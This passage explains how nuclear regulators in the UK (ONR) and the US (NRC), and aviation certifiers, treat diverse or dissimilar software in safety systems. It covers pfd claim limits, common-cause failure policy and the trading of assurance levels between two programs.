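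A particular pair of versions from a single population can also fail together less often than it would if the failures were independent. Versions 3 and 24 in Knight and Leveson's experiment never failed on the same input. Eckhardt and Lee point out that such a pair does not contradict their model, just as two heads in two tosses do not prove that a coin is biased.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* treats the original models as snapshots of programs that keep changing as developers find and remove faults. Debugging makes each version more reliable, but it may also make the versions less diverse. The difficulty function of the programs as first written may therefore be a poor guide to the programs installed in the plant.

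Nobody can measure $\theta(x)$ for a real protection system, because that would take many separately written programs for the same specification. Almeida and colleagues had hundreds or thousands of programs for each exercise, but a nuclear plant has two. Knowing that both handle a demand correctly hardly helps an assessor decide whether 1% or 30% of all possible programs would fail on it. To quantify the joint pfd, an assessor needs evidence about the particular pair, either from testing the two programs together or from an argument that gives a conservative bound.

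## Why do British nuclear inspectors stop at one failure in 10,000 demands?

British inspectors limit the reliability an operator may claim for the programs in a nuclear plant because nobody can measure how difficult each demand is for those programs. For a single computer-based safety system, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepts no claim of a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 1 in 10,000. An operator who needs a lower probability has to add a second system, and the reasons for the limit also determine what kind of second system earns the most credit.

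The limit appears in *Computer Based Safety Systems*, ONR's guide for its inspectors. Issue 7, published in 2023, made no technical changes to Issue 6, and the guide has had an appendix on diverse computer systems since at least Issue 2, which ONR's predecessor published in 2008. The details below may change, because ONR has scheduled the next review for December 2026 and a research project for ONR has looked for improvements to the guidance on software in plant risk analysis. The project used 52 documents, a survey and two workshops. There was no sign of an Issue 8 in early October 2026.

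### Starting from three failures in ten

Unless the operator offers a robust justification, inspectors limit the claim for a computer-based system to a pfd of about 3 × 10⁻¹, or three failures in ten demands. ONR chose this figure so that even a claim of 1 in 10, the weakest that IEC 61508 covers, would clearly need a justification.

The justification has two parts, which ONR calls legs. The first, production excellence, requires the operator to show that the supplier followed accepted standards, ran a modern quality management system and tested every function. People who did not specify or design the system must check it before installation and again on site.

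The second leg is independent confidence building. A team with no ties to the supplier checks the final software completely, preferably by different methods from the supplier's, and reviews the development process and the tests. One common method is static analysis, which looks for faults in the source code without running it. This requires the supplier to hand over the code, so ONR expects operators to make reasonable efforts to obtain it.

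Strength in one leg may reduce what inspectors ask of the other, but both have to be sound. An operator can compensate for specific weaknesses in production with extra work. If that work includes static analysis, the independent team has to do something suitably different, such as use another tool.

Ideally the independent team finds nothing serious. If it finds a significant number of faults, ONR says the operator must correct them, go back through the production process to look for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system. This is reasonable because a process that let many faults through probably let through others that the team missed.

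Using two legs applies diversity to the evidence, and it raises the same question about independence. A British study group liked the idea of separate legs but found it surprisingly difficult to say formally what makes two pieces of evidence independent, or how much confidence they give together (Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations, *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications*, 1997).

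### The limits for each class

Operators sort safety functions by importance into categories A to C, and the systems that perform them into classes 1 to 3. ONR uses the class to decide how rigorous the development must be and what reliability the operator may claim.

| Class of system | Development methods expected at first | pfd accepted at first | Best pfd accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most important) | SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
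| 2 | SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

An operator needs stronger evidence to move from the third column to the fourth. For example, ONR might accept 1 in 100 for a system if the supplier had rigorously applied every relevant SIL 1 method and some of the SIL 2 methods. For a class 2 system at 1 in 1,000, the operator would have to show that the hardware meets that figure and make a strong case for the software on both legs.

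A class 1 system cannot earn more credit by moving to a higher safety integrity level (SIL). ONR already asks for the methods of SIL 4, the most demanding level, but gives credit only for the weakest figure in its range, one failure in 10,000 demands. Inspectors would not accept a claim of one failure in 50,000 because a system had a certificate of compliance with SIL 4.

These figures are what an operator can claim with 95% to 99% confidence, and the software may be much more reliable. Analysts usually calculate the risk of the whole plant from best estimates, at about 50% confidence. ONR may accept a figure below 1 in 10,000 for that calculation alone, if the operator can support it.

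### Where the limit came from

The Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations traces the limit to the licensing of Sizewell B. The British nuclear industry already limited its claims for redundant systems without diversity to one failure in 100,000 demands. Sizewell B's primary protection system ran identical copies of its software in four redundant channels, and it was doubtful whether software deserved even that much credit.

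In 1991 the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, judged that a claim of about 1 in 10,000 was possible if the software fully met demanding requirements, much like today's two legs. It stopped there because it judged that nobody could practicably demonstrate 1 in 100,000 with the techniques available. For example, formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification, were not yet ready for large industrial systems.

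The limit of 1 in 10,000 is largely a round number that some inspectors chose by judgement. No experiment has shown that well-made protection software fails about once in 10,000 demands rather than once in 3,000 or 50,000. ONR cites four documents in support of the limit, but they are not separate measurements. They are the advisory committee's report, which records the inspectorate's own judgement; the common position of the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, to which ONR belongs; IEC 61226, a nuclear standard that the task force cites; and a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

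Judgement also played a large part in deciding whether Sizewell B's software met its target, which was only 1 failure in 1,000 demands. The assessors, including the regulator, agreed that it did, based on evidence from its development, analysis and testing. Others wanted statistical testing, in which testers run the system on a random sample of realistic demands. Those who wanted it did not expect it to support a lower failure rate, but it would have given them more confidence in the 1 in 1,000 figure. The advisory committee found no objective basis for deciding whether the extra confidence was necessary.

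Still, testing time is a practical reason for a limit of roughly this size. A test of the Sizewell B primary system took about five minutes. At that rate, supporting a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 demands with 99% confidence would take about five months of continuous testing, and supporting 1 in 100,000 would take more than four years. Running many test rigs in parallel would shorten the testing, so time alone does not justify a permanent limit.

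A harder problem is knowing which demands to test. Suppose the simulator leaves out plant conditions that account for 1 in 20,000 real demands. The program might fail on all of them, so no number of tests on that simulator can support a claim of 1 in 100,000. According to the advisory committee, many software failures happen only when a program reaches a state it was never designed to handle, as on Ariane 5. The testers must also judge every result correctly, and when failures are rare, a single mistake could matter.

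The exact figure is a convention, but there are good reasons for its order of magnitude. A limit of 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 20,000 would be about as easy to defend, but a limit of 1 in a million would require evidence that nobody has shown how to collect before a system enters service. The advisory committee asked for research into what would make software acceptable below 1 in 10,000, and nearly thirty years later the limit has not changed. ONR leaves open the possibility that better software engineering could justify a lower figure.

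The precise figure also matters less if the plant's safety does not depend on it. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software requires operators to vary the reliability targets and check how the plant's risk changes. If a tenfold error in one system's figure hardly affects the total risk, there is little point in arguing about whether the limit should be twice as high.

### Why a simple hardware system earns more credit

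At Sizewell B, the operator made a stronger claim for the simpler, hard-wired secondary protection system (a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000) than for the computerised primary system (1 in 1,000). To justify even the weaker claim, the company buying the computerised system put about as much effort into evaluating it as the developer had put into building it, the advisory committee reports.

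To reach the required 1 in 10 million, the assessor had to multiply the two figures. A simple enough second system can justify multiplying them, but separate development does not. The advisory committee argues that engineers can be confident a very simple system is free of some kinds of design fault, such as errors in an algorithm. It bases the credit for the second system on this confidence rather than on a general argument that two different systems fail independently.

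Littlewood and Miller's formula shows why this can justify multiplication. Let A be the computer and B the hardware system, with difficulty functions $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. If B has no design faults, it fails only because a part has broken, and a relay that stuck last week will be just as stuck whether the next demand is easy or hard for the computer. So $\theta_B$ is about the same for every demand. Call it $c$. A constant has no covariance with anything, which leaves

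$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = c\,E[\theta_A].$$

This is the product of the two average pfds. It holds however unevenly the computer's failures are spread over the demands, so an assessor does not need to know which demands the program is more likely to fail on.

The argument depends on $c$ being constant. If the hardware has a design fault, it will fail on particular demands, and the computer might mishandle the same ones. A fire that triggers a demand might damage both systems, or an accident might put unusual stress on the relays. Engineers have to rule out or protect against such causes, but checking a few circuits for them is much easier than checking 100,000 lines of code.

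Where a category A function needs diverse safety systems and one is computer-based, ONR expects one of the others not to use computers. The same can apply to category B functions. Replacing the second computer with a programmable chip would not meet this expectation. Engineers describe the chip's circuits in a language much like a programming language, and ONR treats the resulting design as software because it is similarly complex.

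The UK EPR, the reactor design for Hinkley Point C in Somerset, shows the same preference for hardware. Regulators objected that its computer-based control systems were not independent enough, and the designers added a non-computerised safety system as a backup. EDF Energy's *PCSR*, the pre-construction safety report, lists this system under its own platform, UNICORN. The software-based systems use two other platforms, TELEPERM XS and SPPA-T2000, but having two different computer platforms did not remove the need for a non-computerised backup.

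### The special case for two computer systems

An operator may still propose two computer-based systems where a function needs a pfd below 1 in 10,000, but ONR treats this as a special case. Each system must first satisfy both legs of the justification by itself. For the combination, ONR applies a procedure that it uses wherever reliability data do not exist. The case should contain:

- a full examination of the relevant scientific and technical issues
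- a review of what regulators accepted in comparable circumstances
- an independent third-party assessment where the complexity of the system warrants it
- periodic reviews of new technical information and good practice.

ONR adds some requirements that are specific to diverse computers. The operator should:

- use good design practice, such as functional diversity and different equipment
- follow the nuclear standards for producing and assessing diverse systems
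- obtain an independent assessment of everything that could make both systems fail together
- examine the relevant research and put it into practice.

The standards include IEC 60880, on software for category A functions, and IEC 62340, on coping with common-cause failure. ONR finds IEC 61226's section on diversity particularly relevant. That section recommends functional diversity, simple software, dissimilar methods throughout development and conservative reliability claims, and calls for an analysis of common-cause failure in the safety case.

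An operator could do everything on these lists and still not know the joint pfd, and ONR does not say what figure a successful special case would support. ONR says that a claim of very high reliability through software diversity requires different means in every aspect of the systems and their production, including different staff. Inspectors should reduce the claim if the two systems have anything in common, but ONR gives no formula for the reduction.

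The Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations was more willing to suggest a number. It considered claims of extremely high reliability based on complete independence between software systems "not believable", and suggested a rule of thumb that software diversity improves reliability by little more than a factor of ten. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two computer systems at 1 in 10,000 each would give 1 in 100 million. Under the committee's rule, the two together would achieve about 1 in 100,000, which is a hundred times worse than Sizewell B needed.

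The committee based its factor-of-ten rule on Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which an average pair of programs was about 54 times better than an average single program. One of their pairs was no better than its better program alone, so some caution is justified, and even a factor of ten is not guaranteed for every pair. Nobody has tested the rule on industrial protection systems. It is a sensible way to avoid a wildly optimistic claim, but it does not replace evidence about the two programs in the plant.

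Using two computer systems is risky for a designer because there is no figure for how much credit the pair will receive. A project might pay to develop and assess both systems in full and then find that the regulator accepts too little credit for the combination. For custom-built systems, ONR tells its inspectors to discuss the outline of the safety case with the operator early. An operator that pairs a computer system with a simple hardware system has a precedent in Sizewell B and a much clearer reason to multiply the two failure probabilities.

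### What nuclear regulators have agreed together

The common position by the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software separates requirements that all its members agree on from recommendations that most of them support. One requirement is to treat a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands for a single software-based system with extreme caution, which is slightly weaker than ONR's limit. Considering a simple, non-computerised second system is only a recommendation, whereas ONR normally expects one. The 2026 revision did not update the chapters on diversity and reliability.

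Positions differ little on multiplying failure probabilities. The task force knows of no precise method to guarantee statistical independence, and it wants the target for a combination of computer systems to be demonstrably conservative. Its members rely on qualitative arguments about good engineering practice, supported by calculations for limiting cases.

Many of the task force's requirements address ways in which a design may look diverse but not be. The operator must justify everything the channels share, such as a compiler, a software component or a verification method. Many modern sensors also contain software, so two protection systems that use the same sensor model share a program even if their main computers are completely different.

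The task force also limits how designers can use diversity to save money. Two diverse systems that share a function originally meant for one system must normally belong to the same class, so a designer cannot normally pair a class 1 system with a cheaper class 3 one. If a designer decides that diversity is unnecessary, the safety case must include an explanation of how the alternative prevents common-cause failure. The task force considers its positions applicable to new technologies, including artificial intelligence.

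### Small credits that add up

The limit would achieve little if an operator could avoid it by claiming modest credit for many systems. Four systems that each fail on 1 demand in 10 would appear to fail together on only 1 demand in 10,000 if their failures were independent. The task force does not allow such a combination to replace one highly reliable system, and it requires software of the highest possible quality in each diverse system.

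ONR is concerned about a less obvious version of the same problem. A plant's control systems can stop a fault before the protection system has to act. Suppose a fault occurs once a year and three control systems each have a 9 in 10 chance of stopping it. An analyst who multiplies their failure probabilities will conclude that the fault gets past all three only once in a thousand years. The protection system then seems much less important, and the operator might put it in a lower class, which requires less rigorous development.

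But the three control systems may contain the same software fault. If that software fault defeats all three under the conditions this plant fault produces, the plant will need its protection system every year, a thousand times more often than the analyst assumed. The mistake would therefore mean both more frequent demands on the protection system and a less reliable system to meet them.

To prevent this, ONR limits the total credit for such systems in any one sequence of events to a pfd of about 1 in 10. In the example, the operator would have to assume that the protection system is needed at least once every ten years. If the operator wants more credit, inspectors should consider treating each control system as a safety system, which would require both legs of the justification for each one.

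## What does the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ask for instead of a number?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has applicants assume that a hidden design mistake has disabled a digital system in all its redundant channels at once. They then have to show that something prevents this failure, that the plant can withstand it, or that it adds very little risk. An applicant can get a pair of diverse systems approved this way without claiming a probability that both fail together. The NRC has no equivalent of Britain's 1 in 10,000 limit and does not ask applicants how often their software will fail.

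### The 1993 policy

Since 1971, federal design criteria have required applicants to consider systematic failures that affect redundant parts of a protection system at the same time. Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994) explains that with analogue equipment, engineers could usually assume any common-cause failure would come from a slow process such as corrosion, which gives warning. Software made the problem more pressing because its faults give no such warning.

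NRC staff also warned that one fault could defeat several layers of protection. These layers include the plant's normal controls, reactor trip system, emergency cooling, and operator displays. Engineers call this layering defence in depth, and it works only if the layers do not all fail together. Digital designs can combine functions that used to be in separate equipment, so a single fault may affect more than one layer.

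The policy the NRC's commissioners adopted in 1993 required applicants to consider every event in the plant's accident analysis together with a common-cause failure of the digital system. If the failure could disable a safety function, applicants had to provide a diverse means of performing that function or another suitable one. They also had to give the operators separate displays and manual controls.

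The commissioners were more lenient than their staff had proposed, according to the NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087*. They classed these failures as beyond the design basis, meaning too unlikely to include in a plant's ordinary design calculations. Applicants could therefore analyse them with realistic rather than pessimistic assumptions. The commissioners also removed the staff's requirement that the manual controls meet full safety standards, and treated hard-wiring as general guidance.

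### What changed in 2023

Under the 1993 policy, an applicant whose digital system could lose a safety function always needed a diverse backup. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022), then the NRC's executive director for operations, asked the commissioners to allow other solutions as well. He argued that digital design processes and plant risk analysis had matured enough to justify more flexibility.

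The commissioners agreed in May 2023, with some edits. Veil (2023), in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, gives the final text, which has four points. The applicant must:

1. assess the plant's defence in depth and diversity, in proportion to the risk significance of the digital system, and show that the assessment has identified and addressed its vulnerabilities to common-cause failure
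2. analyse each assumed failure using best estimates, a risk-informed approach or both
3. show that measures can reasonably prevent or mitigate each failure, or that it is not risk significant, and provide a diverse backup if a failure is risk significant and no other measure is adequate
4. provide independent and diverse displays and controls in the main control room, so that operators can start critical safety functions by hand, or propose a different approach that is just as safe.

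The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, wanted the requirement for manual controls to depend on risk. Dorman refused, because operators without separate controls could do nothing if a common-cause failure disabled the digital system. The commissioners then allowed an alternative approach, which gave the industry some of the flexibility it wanted.

### Showing that the plant can cope

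The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) tells the agency's reviewers how to apply the policy. Its ninth revision took effect 30 days after publication on 1 May 2024, according to the NRC's *Final Revision to Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024). Applicants do not have to follow it, but they must explain where they depart from it and why their alternative is acceptable.

Suppose a coolant pump stops and the digital trip system does nothing. The analyst can start from realistic values for power, temperature and pressure, and does not have to add an unrelated accident such as a burst pipe. The analyst can also assume that equipment the fault cannot affect works as designed. A separate system might drop the control rods a few seconds later, or an operator might do it by hand. The analyst calculates what happens to the plant before the rods drop.

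For an event that operators should expect during the plant's life, any radiation release must stay within 10% of the regulatory dose guideline, and the reactor's coolant system must remain intact. For a rarer accident, the release may reach the full guideline value, but the containment must remain intact.

The backup can be an existing system, a new one or a manual action. Some plants already have a separate system for when the reactor fails to trip, and an applicant can rely on it if the same fault would not disable it. For a manual action, the applicant has to show that operators can perform it reliably and in time. The manual controls should connect downstream of any equipment that the fault could affect.

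The backup does not have to be safety-grade equipment if its quality is good enough for the job. This can make diversity much cheaper than under the common position of the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, which normally puts both systems in the same class.

The NRC's approach avoids a number for the software but still depends on a judgement about probability. The applicant has to document why the backup is unlikely to suffer the same common-cause failure as the main system, and the NRC does not say how unlikely that must be. A reviewer might reasonably call failure unlikely for a backup that fails in 1 in 10 of the cases where the main system fails, and also for one that fails in 1 in 1,000, although the second protects the plant far better.

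### Diversity inside the digital system

An applicant can avoid the assumption of total failure by building diversity into the digital system itself. According to the NRC, reviewers should accept this if the application meets five criteria:

- Each diverse part can perform every safety function by itself, and the diversity is sufficient to deal with unwanted actuations as well as failures to act.
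- The parts do not rely on common components to perform the safety function, and their equipment and software are not vulnerable to the same common-cause failures.
- The parts do not share resources, such as power supplies, memory or communications modules, whose failure could stop a safety function or put the plant in a condition that nobody could reasonably mitigate. They also do not share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect more than one part.
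- Each part is reliable and available in the plant conditions where the operators need it.
- Periodic checks confirm that each part still works.

The restriction on tools matters because two programs can be written in different languages and run on different processors but still depend on the same configuration tool. If that tool writes the wrong trip limit into both, these differences will not prevent the error.

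NEI objected to an earlier draft of the restriction on shared resources because losing a shared power supply may simply trip the reactor, which is safe. The NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan* accepts this, and the staff limited the restriction to failures with dangerous effects. They did not add the same qualification for shared tools.

If the application meets all five criteria, the reviewer removes the common-cause failure from further consideration. This is more generous than the British approach, in which inspectors treat two computer-based systems as a special case and may still reduce the claim. The NRC reasons that diverse parts will contain different design defects, so a failure in one will not lead to a failure in another. But Brilliant, Knight and Leveson found that different mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input. The criteria cover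 shared causes thoroughly, but none addresses whether the same demands are difficult for both parts.

### Testing every possible input

A system may not need diversity if it is simple enough for tests to show that its design has no remaining defects. Identical copies would then share no design defects, so the reviewer can again exclude common-cause failure from consideration.

The standard of proof is exhaustive testing. Testers must try every possible combination and sequence of inputs, including analogue readings above and below the normal range. They must also cover every logic path the system can execute and every change between operating modes, and check all the outputs in every case. They may leave out only unused inputs that the system can force to a safe state. The tested system must accurately represent the one the operator will install.

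Suppose a trip device reads two sensors, each of which can report 4,096 different values. A test rig that runs a million tests a second could test all of the roughly 17 million combinations in 17 seconds. With four sensors, it would need almost nine years. Two sensors would take just as long if the output also depended on the previous reading from each. Even a small program that remembers past readings can therefore be too complicated to test exhaustively.

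Statistical testing cannot meet this standard, because a random sample may miss the case that contains a fault. Exhaustive testing covers every case, but it only shows that the device does what the testers expected. If the specification omits a dangerous condition, the expected results may be wrong too. The NRC relies on careful development and hazard analysis to find such errors.

### A lighter assessment for less important systems

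Reviewers sort systems by how much the plant's safety depends on them. A reactor trip system always needs the detailed assessment. A control room chiller is also safety-related, but it does not need such a rigorous assessment because the operators have other ways to control the temperature and can shut the plant down if necessary.

For less important systems, the applicant can make a qualitative case that a common-cause failure is sufficiently unlikely. The NRC defines "sufficiently unlikely" as much less likely than the other kinds of failure in the plant's safety analysis. The applicant bases the case on the design's features, the quality of the development process, and operating experience, and must support it with analyses of how the system could fail. Good operating experience can sometimes make up for doubts about the design or the process.

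Software developers find this kind of evidence easiest to produce, and the NRC does not accept it on its own for a reactor trip system. The Airbus A330 failure at Taipei supports that caution, because the computers failed together despite a long service record.

NEI wanted the guidance to cover only important safety systems, such as reactor trip and emergency cooling. The NRC declined because a change to a less important system can also require an amendment to the plant's licence. Reviewers assess connected systems by the standards for the most important one. NEI asked why this should apply if data flow only outwards from the safety system. The NRC staff replied that they could not set conditions that would make such a link harmless in every design.

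### Attempts to measure diversity

Several of these routes require "sufficient" diversity, and the NRC has twice sponsored research to define that term more precisely. Preckshot's 1994 method divides a protection system into blocks, such as computers or software modules. The analyst assumes that identical blocks fail together and looks for places where neither diversity nor another layer of defence makes up for the loss.

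The analyst considers six attributes to decide whether two blocks are diverse. Human diversity means different people, equipment diversity means different hardware, and software diversity means different programs. Design diversity means different technical approaches to the same problem. Signal diversity means the blocks respond to different measurements, such as temperature and pressure, and functional diversity means they protect the plant by different physical means.

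Licensees found the method difficult to apply because nobody had told them which combinations of attributes would be acceptable. The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* reported in 2010 that licensees typically concluded human diversity was the only attribute they could use with little regulatory uncertainty. This was unfortunate because Knight and Leveson had shown that having different people write programs is not enough to make the programs fail independently.

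Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory wrote the 2010 report to determine how much diversity is enough. They studied practice in aerospace, aviation, chemical plants, railways and nuclear plants outside the United States, and grouped acceptable combinations into three strategies.

| Strategy | Difference between the systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fundamentally different technologies | Analogue and digital |
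| B | Different approaches within digital technology | A microprocessor and a programmable chip |
| C | Different architectures within one approach | Two makes of microprocessor |

Only strategy A resembles the pairing that British inspectors prefer. Like ONR, the NRC counts the logic in a programmable chip as software, so both systems in the strategy B example depend on software.

The researchers also developed a tool that scores how diverse a proposed design is, so that engineers can compare it with others. The NRC warns that nobody has benchmarked this method and that applicants should not use it as the sole basis for justifying their diversity. Benchmarking it would require checking the scores against how often pairs of real systems fail together, which nobody knows for reactor protection.

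A score could easily mislead. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a score based on the people, language and specification would be the same for a pair of programs that gained nothing from diversity and a pair that never failed together.

In the 2024 revision, the staff removed both reports from the criteria for accepting diversity because reviewers might have mistaken them for official guidance. The staff still lists them as useful background documents. Removing them from the criteria avoids false precision, but leaves applicants without a clear answer to the question the Oak Ridge researchers set out to settle.

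### Doing without a diverse backup

The 2023 policy lets applicants propose measures other than diversity. One example is a watchdog timer, a device that puts the equipment in a safe state if a program stops sending it regular signals. The staff mentioned it at NEI's request, with the condition that the timer not depend on the digital system's software. A watchdog can detect a program that freezes, but not one that keeps running and calculates the wrong answer.

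EPRI, the industry's research institute, says better development practices can also reduce the likelihood of digital common-cause failures, and some design features can limit how far they spread. The industry's draft safety case for the 2023 policy uses EPRI's methods for analysing hazards and reliability. Engineers identify the credible and likely sources of common-cause failure, then show that they have prevented, mitigated or otherwise dealt with each one.

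The NRC and NEI have disagreed about how complete that list must be. In its draft of the 2024 guidance, the NRC asked for independent confirmation that a hazard analysis was correct and complete. NEI argued that this was stricter than the rules for ordinary accidents, where analysts cover the most credible and limiting events without claiming to have found them all. NEI also saw no need for an independent check.

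The NRC replied that plants have diverse systems because nobody can be sure that a design is free of common-cause failures. An applicant who wants less diversity therefore needs more confidence that the analysis has not missed anything. The staff dropped the independent confirmation, but in the final guidance they still expect applicants to show that the analysis is "sufficiently correct and complete".

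NEI is right that nobody can prove a hazard analysis complete. But the staff have the stronger argument, because a diverse backup can protect the plant from a fault nobody thought of, while measures chosen from a list of known hazards may not.

### Why the NRC assumes that the failure is certain

An applicant can also argue that a common-cause failure would add too little risk to matter. The analyst calculates the plant's risk twice, once as if the failure never happens and once as if it is certain. If $f_e$ is how often event $e$ occurs each year, and $c_e$ and $b_e$ are the chances that it leads to core damage with and without the common-cause failure, the increase in core damage frequency is roughly

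$$\Delta = \sum_e f_e\,(c_e - b_e).$$

The NRC treats the failure as not risk significant if this increase is below 1 in a million per year and the increase in the frequency of large early releases of radioactivity is below 1 in 10 million per year. Standard design and checking are then enough. Above these limits, the applicant must provide a stronger justification as the risk rises.

Suppose a plant needs its trip system once a year, and the remaining equipment and operators fail to prevent core damage 1 time in 1,000. The increase in core damage frequency is about 1 in 1,000 per year, a thousand times the limit for core damage. If a plant needs a system only once in a thousand years, and the other protection fails 1 time in 10,000, the increase is 1 in 10 million per year, which meets the limit. The calculation gives no credit for well-made software because it assumes the software has failed.

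If the applicant could instead assume that the trip system has a common-cause failure on only 1 demand in 10,000, the first figure would fall to 1 in 10 million and also pass. NEI accepted that applicants would start by assuming that failure was certain, but it did not want this to become a criterion for approval. Some risk models, such as those for fires, already contain pessimistic assumptions, and adding another could distort the results. NEI asked the NRC to accept justified best estimates in those cases.

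The staff refused because experience so far does not give them confidence in any estimate of how likely these failures are. Dorman adds that current plant risk models leave out many details of digital hardware and software, so the staff cannot use them to compare how much different design techniques reduce risk.

A best estimate would decide the outcome in the example above, and nobody could check it, though NEI is right that assuming the worst can make it harder to see which improvements matter most. The NRC lets reviewers accept a cautious value below 1 if the applicant gives a technical basis for it and shows that the plant still has adequate defence in depth. The staff say they may consider best estimates if future experience makes the probabilities more trustworthy. For the most important systems, they have promised to inform the commissioners before approving any case that relies on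 design techniques to make the failure less likely.

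## How much credit do aircraft certifiers give for dissimilar software?

Aviation engineers usually call diverse software "dissimilar". Aircraft certifiers let a manufacturer develop software somewhat less rigorously if a second, independent program would also have to fail before the aircraft was lost. They do not multiply the two programs' failure probabilities, because they do not assign failure probabilities to software. Like the NRC, they also want to know how the design would cope with an undetected mistake.

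### Levels of rigour instead of failure rates

Certifiers class an outcome as catastrophic if it prevents continued safe flight and landing, and no single failure on a large aircraft may cause one. Engineers calculate how likely several parts that wear out are to fail together, but for software they decide how bad the consequences of a mistake could be and choose a development assurance level (DAL) to match. Level A applies if a mistake could contribute to a catastrophe, B if the result could be hazardous, C if major and D if minor. Level E is for software that cannot affect safety.

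In DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, the software's level determines which objectives the developer must satisfy. Level A has the most rigorous objectives and level E has none. At level D, developers no longer have to satisfy the objectives for detailed requirements and source code, according to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the US regulator's engineers. The European regulator, EASA, accepts the standard as one way, but not the only way, to meet its regulations in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017).

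In *Explicate '78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the safety argument that DO-178C implies. They found that the argument relies on a separate safety process and on correct system requirements. A developer could therefore satisfy every level A objective and still deliver a program that correctly implements dangerous requirements. They also found it hard to identify the reasoning that connects the standard's evidence to its conclusions.

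A level describes how carefully people developed the software, and nobody can convert it into a failure rate. Level B programs might fail ten times as often as level A programs, or no more often. Testing cannot settle the question, because the usual target for catastrophic failures, about one in a billion flight hours, is far too low to confirm. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, considers the evidence that the approach works and possible explanations for why it does. He also warns that certification is becoming harder as aircraft systems interact more.

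### Protection that nobody can measure

Ashmore and colleagues report that DO-178C contains two cautions about dissimilar software. First, developers cannot usually measure how dissimilar two versions are, or how much protection the dissimilarity gives, so they normally use dissimilar software in addition to the standard's other activities. Second, any work they finish before the versions separate can put the same mistake into both.

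The standard lets developers change some of how they verify dissimilar versions. The FAA guide lists the relevant sections under "Alternative Methods", and they cover verification on different processors, source code, tools and simulators. The developer has to show that the modified verification still satisfies the objectives and is equally good at finding errors in each version. So a developer cannot skip some of the tests for one version by arguing that the other version would make up for its mistakes.

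The same heading covers software reliability models, which estimate a failure rate from data such as the failures found during testing. DO-178C gives no guidance on using them, because the committee that wrote it did not think the available methods gave trustworthy enough results. An applicant who wants credit for such a model has to persuade the certification authority that it is sound. An assessor who wanted to multiply two software failure rates would therefore have no accepted way to obtain either rate.

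### Trading levels between two programs

Credit for dissimilar software comes mainly from ARP4754A, the 2010 revision of an industry standard for developing aircraft and their systems. Qian, Guo and colleagues explain that the revision added a method for assigning levels and separated the level of a function from the level of an item, a piece of software or hardware that performs the function.

Engineers first work out which combinations of errors could cause each dangerous condition. They call each combination a functional failure set, and the functions or items in it are its members. If one error is enough, the set has one member. If two independent programs both have to go wrong, it has two. Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, gives a simplified version of the rules, which for sets of one or two members comes to this:

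| Worst outcome | One member | Two members, option 1 | Two members, option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | A, and the other no lower than C | B and B |
| Hazardous | B | B, and the other no lower than D | C and C |
| Major | C | C, and the other at the level its own effects require | D and D |

Suppose two independent flight control programs can each keep an aircraft flying. The aircraft is lost only if both go wrong, and losing either one alone would have no worse than a major effect. The next table applies the catastrophic row to various pairs.

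| Levels of the two programs | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Accepted | One is at A and the other is above the minimum |
| A and C | Accepted | One is at A and the other is at the minimum |
| B and B | Accepted | Both are at B |
| A and D | Refused | D is below the minimum for the second program |
| B and C | Refused | Neither is at A, and only one is at B |
| C and C | Refused | Neither is at A or B |

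A manufacturer can therefore lower one program by two levels or both by one. Two level C programs are never enough, however different they are, and adding a third program does not let the first two drop any further. IEC 61508 similarly limits the gain to one level for industrial systems.

Each program must also have a level high enough for the damage it could do by itself. If losing the second program alone would be hazardous, that program must be at level B, so the certifier would also refuse a pairing of A and C. Anything the programs share needs the same check. If both run on the same operating system, one mistake in it could disable both, so the operating system forms a set with one member and must be at level A.

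These rules are a convention, since nobody has shown that two independent level B programs fail together as rarely as one level A program fails. Going by Eckhardt and Lee's model, whether they do would depend on how many conditions are hard for both teams, which can't be determined from a program's level. The limit on the reduction is useful partly because it keeps the damage small if the certifier has overestimated the independence. In a comment that EASA published, Airbus agreed that the agency's guidance might allow credit for system architecture, but did not want assigning a level to count as a safety objective in its own right.

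The standard has a newer revision, ARP4754B. Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained* and DMD Solutions' *Release of ARP4754B* say the main development principles carry over. But AFuzion's *ARP4754A 🡢 ARP4754B* lists changes to level assignment among the main updates, so a manufacturer should check the combinations above against the new text before relying on them. The older revision still matters because, according to Jama Software, the FAA has not revised the circular that recognises it and EASA has not formally adopted the new one.

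### What counts as independent

The lower levels are available only if the two members are independent. ARP4754A recognises two kinds of independence that can protect against a development mistake. Functional independence means that the members perform different functions, so a mistake in one set of requirements is unlikely to appear in the other. Item development independence means that the developers produced the two pieces of software or hardware differently enough to make a shared mistake unlikely.

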